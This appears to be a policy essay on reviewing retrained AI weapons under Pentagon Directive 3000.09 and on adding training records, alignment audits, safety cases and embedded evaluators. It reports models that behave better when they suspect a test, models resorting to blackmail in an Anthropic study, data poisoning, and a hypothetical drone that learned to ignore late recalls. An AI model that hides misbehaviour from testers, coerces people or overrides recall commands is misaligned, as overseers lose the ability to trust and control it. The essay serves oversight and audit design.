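The Department of Defense compares an updated weapon with the approved version, not with the previous version. Ten small updates could therefore add up to a substantial difference even if none was substantial by itself. But a service would notice this only if it kept the approved version and compared each new version with it.

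The service also makes the first judgment about whether a change is substantial. Paragraph 2.2.b calls for a written record of decisions that a weapon is exempt because of its intended use, but not of decisions that a change isn't substantial, so the three officials might never learn that anyone had considered the question.

### Same code, new weights

Suppose the officials approved version 1 of the drone. After the bus incident, the contractor updates its simulator to include recalls at every stage of flight and retrains the control policy. Version 2 has the same code and network structure, and only the file of parameters, or weights, is new.

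| What must not substantially differ | Version 1 | Version 2 | Does it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System algorithms | The network with its original weights | The same network with new weights | Unclear |
| Missions | Destroying mobile launchers in a set area | The same | No |
| Environments | Desert and farmland | The same | No |
| Targets | Missile launchers | The same | No |
| Expected countermeasures | Jamming and decoys | The same | No |

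Whether version 2 needs a new review therefore depends on the word "algorithms", which the glossary doesn't define.

A programme manager could argue that weights are data, and that loading new ones is like loading a new map. On this view, an algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and version 2 does the same additions and multiplications in the same order, with different numbers. The manager could also argue that the directive calls for rapid correction, and that two senior reviews for each correction would defeat that purpose. They might even encourage a service to leave a known fault alone or ask for a waiver.

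A sceptical official could argue that retraining changes the algorithm. Section 3.b requires that engineers be able to reprogram *algorithms* "on new input data". The obvious way to reprogram a trained model is to retrain it, and reprogramming an algorithm presumably changes it. The weights also determine what the drone does when an operator recalls it. If an engineer had typed "ignore recalls in the last 30 seconds" into the code, people would call that line part of the algorithm.

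The official has the better argument about the word, but the change must also be substantial. Counting the weights that changed doesn't settle this, because thousands can shift slightly without altering a single action. A more useful measure is the share of situations x in which the two versions act differently:

D = P(a₁(x) ≠ a₂(x)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions that the versions choose. Even this can mislead. If version 2 differs only by obeying late recalls, the versions part ways on about one ordinary flight in 10,000, which looks trivial, but that is the flight with the bus. If version 2 merely prefers to turn left where version 1 turned right, D could be large and the difference harmless.

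Much therefore depends on whether the officials worded the original approval to cover one particular set of weights or any version that does the same job.

Because of this uncertainty, a manager who wanted to avoid the question of re-review might retrain the drone rather than add a hand-written override, even though the override is easier to check. An override adds code, so it changes the drone's algorithms more obviously than retraining does. The September instruction on AI-assisted programming that MeriTalk described could make retraining more attractive still, because a person would have to approve an override that an AI tool wrote, but not necessarily a new file of weights.

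### What retesting would still catch

Section 3.c requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" after a weapon's initial operational test, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. New weights change the system, so the section applies whether or not weights count as algorithms. Much of this testing, known as regression testing, consists of repeating earlier tests. The Department of Defense requires testers to use its best available methods, including simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible.

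If version 2 obeyed fewer recalls a minute before impact than version 1 did, repeating the original trials would probably show it. But if the retraining failed and version 2 still ignored late recalls, a test that checked only whether the recall function had degraded would find nothing wrong. The directive also doesn't define "critical safety features". A recall function surely counts, but the order in which a model ranks targets might not.

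The same section requires testing to identify "other relevant changes" in the weapon, which could be more useful. Testers could run the old and new versions through a million identical simulated situations and examine every disagreement. If the versions disagreed once in every 10,000 situations, there would be about 100 cases to examine. Testers wouldn't need to guess beforehand what had changed, but they would miss faults that both versions share and situations that the simulator leaves out.

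These results go to testers and the programme, but section 3.c does not require anyone to send them to the three officials. A modified weapon does need a legal review under paragraph 2.9.c, so at least one other group would learn of the change. Section 3.c leaves much to the discretion of the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office has about half its former staff.

### Replacing commercial models within 30 days

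Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy could make changes to models far more frequent. It orders the chief digital and AI officer to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The target covers the frontier models that AI companies sell, so it would affect a language model that plans strikes but probably not the drone's control policy. The strategy does not exempt weapons from Directive 3000.09.

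Fast replacement helps with correction because the department could drop a faulty model quickly. The strategy also calls for operators' feedback "within days not years", and one of its projects, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up simulation, which testers could use to compare versions.

But detection would probably get worse. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor much more than a retrained drone does, so the old test results are less useful, and 30 days is a short time to repeat the tests. Each model would also be in use for less time. If the department replaces a model after 60 days, a fault that appears once in 100 days on average has only a 45% chance of appearing before then, and the replacement may have the same fault or a different one.

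The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate blockers, and it tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define "alignment", which could mean the alignment of AI models or agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, the strategy offers little support to an official who wants another month to investigate a new model.

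### Suppliers' changes to fielded models

By contrast, the White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, bars suppliers from making changes that "materially modify" a model without the government's approval. AI companies often update their models remotely, so this rule helps to keep the model that testers examined in service. It also gives the department an opportunity to demand new tests before an update.

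But the memorandum doesn't specify who should approve a change or what evidence the supplier must provide, and "materially" is as vague as "substantially". Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect the government to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, so the details may depend on the contracts.

The rule could also delay a correction. It covers the ability to disable a system as well as to modify it. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company therefore can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns about how the military is using it. This restriction is reasonable because a supplier that switched off a planning model mid-battle could get people killed. But the developer is often the first to discover a fault in its own model, perhaps through another customer. It could still warn the department,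 which would then have to decide whether to stop using the model, accept an update or keep using it unchanged.

The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security, including methods for "conformity verification and sustainment" of high-security systems. These were due at the White House by 3 October 2026. Any comparison between versions depends on knowing that the fielded model is the one testers approved. Conformity checks could confirm this, but they wouldn't reveal a fault that the approved model already had.

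### Reusing approvals for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, which the Pentagon released on 2 October, deals with changed systems more directly. Under the memo, military services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. These safety reviews are separate from the senior review, which many counter-drone weapons probably don't need.

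A retrained model might count as a new configuration. If it didn't, someone would have to show that retraining had created a new risk before ordering the review that might find that risk. That evidence may not exist yet if the fault appears only in untested conditions.

Sharing test results can improve detection when the services are testing the same model. Suppose four services each fly 75 trials of one counter-drone weapon without a failure. Each could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 4%, but together they could conclude that it is below about 1%. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo also makes a joint task force, JIATF-401, a repository for technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. The Army could then learn within days of a fault that the Navy found. But the pooled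 failure rate would be misleading if the services had flown versions with different weights under the same name.

According to ExecutiveGov, approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. A time limit could help because it sets a date for reviewing the weapon again with data from actual use.

The memo puts more pressure on officials who want to wait. They must explain any denial in writing, and if they take longer than 30 days, the requester will notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were told in a corrected copy dated 5 November to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official who suspects that retraining has changed a weapon's behaviour usually has only a suspicion to record, and needs time for the trials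 that could confirm it, although delay does carry a risk when hostile drones are flying over a base.

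## Ways to bring evidence about training into the reviews

The three officials can already withhold approval until they learn how a contractor trained a weapon. But they have no standard request that the services can prepare for in advance, and no specialists to interpret the answers. American defence policy already includes parts of both, and AI companies have been testing other parts on their own models since the summer of 2026.

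### What defence policy already requires

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness is probably the hardest of these to test, because its definition includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". An official could cite that definition to ask for trials in conditions that the training left out. But robustness is a standard for performance, so a contractor could meet it with test results alone.

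According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the four properties mean in practice that a system is secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and severable. The drone could fit that description and still have its rule about late recalls if nobody had tested a late recall. The Council also notes that the memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract, which is useful because a contract could require training records. But according to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum dropped its predecessor's multi-layered reviews before deployment.

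The September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted programming comes closer to requiring a training record, since it makes teams record the models and datasets they use. If an AI tool wrote the drone's boundary check, the record would include the tool's name but not how its developer trained it. The record probably also wouldn't cover the simulator in which the drone learned about recalls, because the contractor used the simulator to train a model, not to write code. A similar rule for models inside weapons would need only a few more items, such as the reward function, the simulator's settings and the changes to each.

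In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress also set up a team from across the Pentagon to build a common framework for assessing AI models (section 1533) and ordered a security policy for the department's AI (section 1512). Better security might stop a saboteur from tampering with a model, but the drone's fault arose without sabotage. The assessment framework is more promising because it could include asking how a model's developer trained it. But it could instead mean scoring the finished model on a list of tasks, which would be one more behavioural test.

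### Four possible additions

None of these measures requires anyone to examine how a weapon was trained. Requiring four kinds of evidence would, and the officials could receive them at different times.

| Evidence | What the service would submit | At which review | Who could assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Datasets or simulator settings, the reward function, and logs of training runs | Plans at the first, full records at the second | Test agencies and the Pentagon's AI office |
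| Alignment audit | A report on what auditors tried, what they found and what access they had | The second, and also the first if a commercial model already exists | Outside specialists with security clearances |
| Safety case | A written argument that the training was safe enough, with its evidence and a dissent | A draft at the first, a final version at the second | A reviewer independent of the developer, then the officials |
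| Embedded evaluators | Findings from people who work inside the developer | Both, with updates after fielding | The evaluators, who would brief the working group |

### Training records

For the drone, a reader might need only a chart of when the simulator sent recalls to know which trial to request. The reward function would show how the contractor had weighed a destroyed launcher against an ignored recall. Such records show gaps and bad incentives, but they can't show which of two equally rewarded rules the drone learned, so somebody still has to run the trial.

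Records are probably the cheapest of the four options. The contractor already has most of the files, so the main costs are keeping them organised and paying people to read them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines OpenAI has proposed for its own training call for AI agents and people to review training datasets, and for tamper-proof storage of the transcripts of what agents did. A defence contractor could do both without waiting for a new directive.

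Reading the training data is much less useful for a language model, because there is so much of it. If planted documents were as rare as in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, and all documents were about the same length, a reviewer who read 100,000 random documents would have only a 15% chance of seeing a planted one, and might not recognise it.

### An independent alignment audit

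Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. An audit for a senior review could be narrower. The auditors would look for unintended goals in the planning model, with access to its weights and to the version from before the contractor fine-tuned it.

Access to a model's weights can help show whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, although such access did little to help the AI auditor in AuditBench find planted behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic investigated this in a model that told its testers it suspected a test, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time. Researchers found internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed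 such features, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement. Testers who could only chat with the model would have struggled to tell how much of the improvement came from recognising tests.

The work need not take long. In the games described earlier, people spent between two hours and 240 person-hours on a set of five models, although automated tools did much of the preparation for the two-hour game. Finding skilled auditors with clearances may be harder than paying them. The memorandum might eventually help, since it orders a "strategic reserve" of AI specialists from outside government.

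For the drone's control policy, an auditor would do better to use search-based testing or mathematical proof.

### A safety case for the training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea to training by requiring companies to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

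The fullest account of the procedure is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The training team explains how it has reviewed its datasets and scoring rules, and how it has contained and monitored the model. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate risk estimate, to which the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. After a serious incident, researchers rerun parts of the training with selected changes to find the cause.

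This resembles the Pentagon's senior review, except that the leaders judge the training as well as the product. The dissent would be the most valuable part to copy. Someone writing a dissent about the drone would have reason to list everything the simulator held constant, which might well include recall timing. A safety case can therefore expose weak reasoning and missing evidence, but it won't reveal a fault that neither the team nor the dissenter imagines.

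OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make these safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also worried about relying on a list of risks, and that concern applies equally to weapons.

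A developer's case would also not cover everything an official needs. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves out downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model. A contractor that adapts a commercial model for planning strikes would be one of them. It would have to write its own case for its fine-tuning and for the military setting, and that case would have to fit with the developer's.

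These measures take considerable time and money. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had put safety cases into use and required a safety review before each stage of development, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and that tighter security in the research environments had caused significant costs and delays. A small control policy with no network access would need far less monitoring and security. For the drone, the main expense would be the engineers' time to write the argument and answer the dissent.

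### Evaluators inside the developer

Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company kept its safety commitments, and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

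In October, Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal systems, starting with six people. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

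Someone inside the company can learn things that were never written down. If an engineer had spaced out the simulated recalls to make the drone's training run faster, a log might show the spacing but not the reason for it or the engineer's doubts about it. Private interviews with staff, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help uncover such details. The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency already places government staff in weapons factories to check quality, but they would need colleagues who understand reward functions to check training as well.

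The METR arrangement has gaps that matter for weapons. It excludes model architecture and customer data, which would presumably include data from military use of Claude. Experts also told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that they worried about evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. The Pentagon could choose the evaluators for a senior review instead.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. Evaluating a drone contractor would take much less work, but the department might have dozens of contractors to cover. It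 would make sense to embed evaluators only at companies whose models go into many weapons, and to rely on records and occasional visits for the rest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law on frontier AI based on five principles, including embedded evaluators, risk assessments, and requirements for testing and auditing. Such a law could produce evidence that the Pentagon could request, but it might not cover a contractor that trains only small control policies.

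### Delay, trade secrets and classified data

The White House argues against adding to the reviews. In a memorandum, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Such delays put soldiers in more danger if an enemy fields a better drone first.

Amodei shares the concern about authoritarian states but argues that companies can slow down enough to check their models without halting progress. For weapons, the strength of the objection depends on when the checks happen. Formal development often takes years, so a contractor could assemble training records and a safety case alongside its other work. The objection is much stronger for commercial models that the Pentagon wants to deploy within 30 days of release. A full audit would be hard to fit into that time, so the department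 would have to rely on evaluators already inside the company.

Developers object for a different reason. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic considers details of its computing and training commercially sensitive, but also thinks evaluators need to know how it trained its models. A source told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Redaction can therefore remove the information an evaluator is looking for.

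Confidentiality concerns should be easier to settle for a senior review than for a public report, since the three officials don't have to publish anything. Evaluators could read the training records on the developer's premises and give the officials only their findings. The developer could also let auditors examine a model's activations through the developer's own tools, without giving them a copy of the weights.

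Classified data raises the opposite problem, because the government holds the secrets. Treutlein and colleagues' results suggest that an audit of a planning model needs realistic military material, which most AI auditors aren't cleared to see. The White House asks for testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" and for partnerships with AI companies that may include help with vetting staff. Cleared auditors could work on a government network with the contractor's model and real plans, but there would be few of them, and outside researchers couldn't check their work.

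### Audits that give false assurance

Some critics doubt that the methods are good enough to use. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which researchers look for AI secretly working against its users. Many of the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The institute compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers overinterpreted chimpanzees' use of sign language. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, called the methodology flawed and "effectively designed to grab headlines". José Orallo, who studies machine learning evaluation at Cambridge, said AI evaluation was "in disarray".

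Aengus Lynch led an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail after he had deliberately closed off their other options. He defended such extreme scenarios because he thought a shocking demonstration was a good way to teach people about the risks. That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but an official deciding on a weapon needs to know how likely the behaviour is.

Most of these critics worried about exaggerated alarms. A reassuring report might be more dangerous in a senior review, because officials under pressure to approve would have little reason to question it. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception partly because it recognised tests.

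Auditors could answer much of the criticism by measuring their own success rate. A contractor could train ten extra copies of the drone's control policy, each with a different planted fault, and mix them with clean copies. If the auditors found seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate on faults like these would run from about 35% to 93%. That range is wide, but it would give officials a rough idea of how far to trust a clean report, and the clean copies would show how often the auditors raised false alarms. Training extra copies of a small policy takes little compute. For a large language model, the contractor could plant the faults by fine-tuning, although natural faults might be harder or easier to find.

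### Limiting the weapon instead

Another view is that officials should worry less about what a weapon has learned and more about where, when and against what it can fire. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons' targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which commanders use them, for example by keeping them away from civilians.

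Limits have an advantage over audits because they can work regardless of what the weapon has learned. If hand-written software shuts the drone down after 20 minutes or at the edge of a rectangle, nothing the drone has learned can keep it going past those limits, provided that training can't affect that software. Engineers can read the code, and testers can check it at every edge. The directive already requires a weapon's design to keep engagements within limits of time and area, so this approach would add little to existing requirements.

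But the drone that flew on towards the bus broke no such limit. It attacked a real launcher, inside its area and within its allotted time. A ban on using it near roads might have kept the bus safe, but would also have ruled out attacks on any launcher near a road. Limits on targets also depend on recognition, so a rule that the drone may attack only missile launchers doesn't protect a tractor that its classifier mistakes for one.

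OpenAI's experience with its own models supports both sides. During training, it depends heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm. But it concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone, and it now also monitors its models' behaviour.

Along with limits, the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Many trained weapons would be hard to understand that well without some evidence about training. For a drone with a short flight and a small warhead, limits probably reduce risk more than audits do. They help much less with a language model that plans strikes, because its output is a document, and a misleading plan can stay within every limit on area, time and target that a commander sets.
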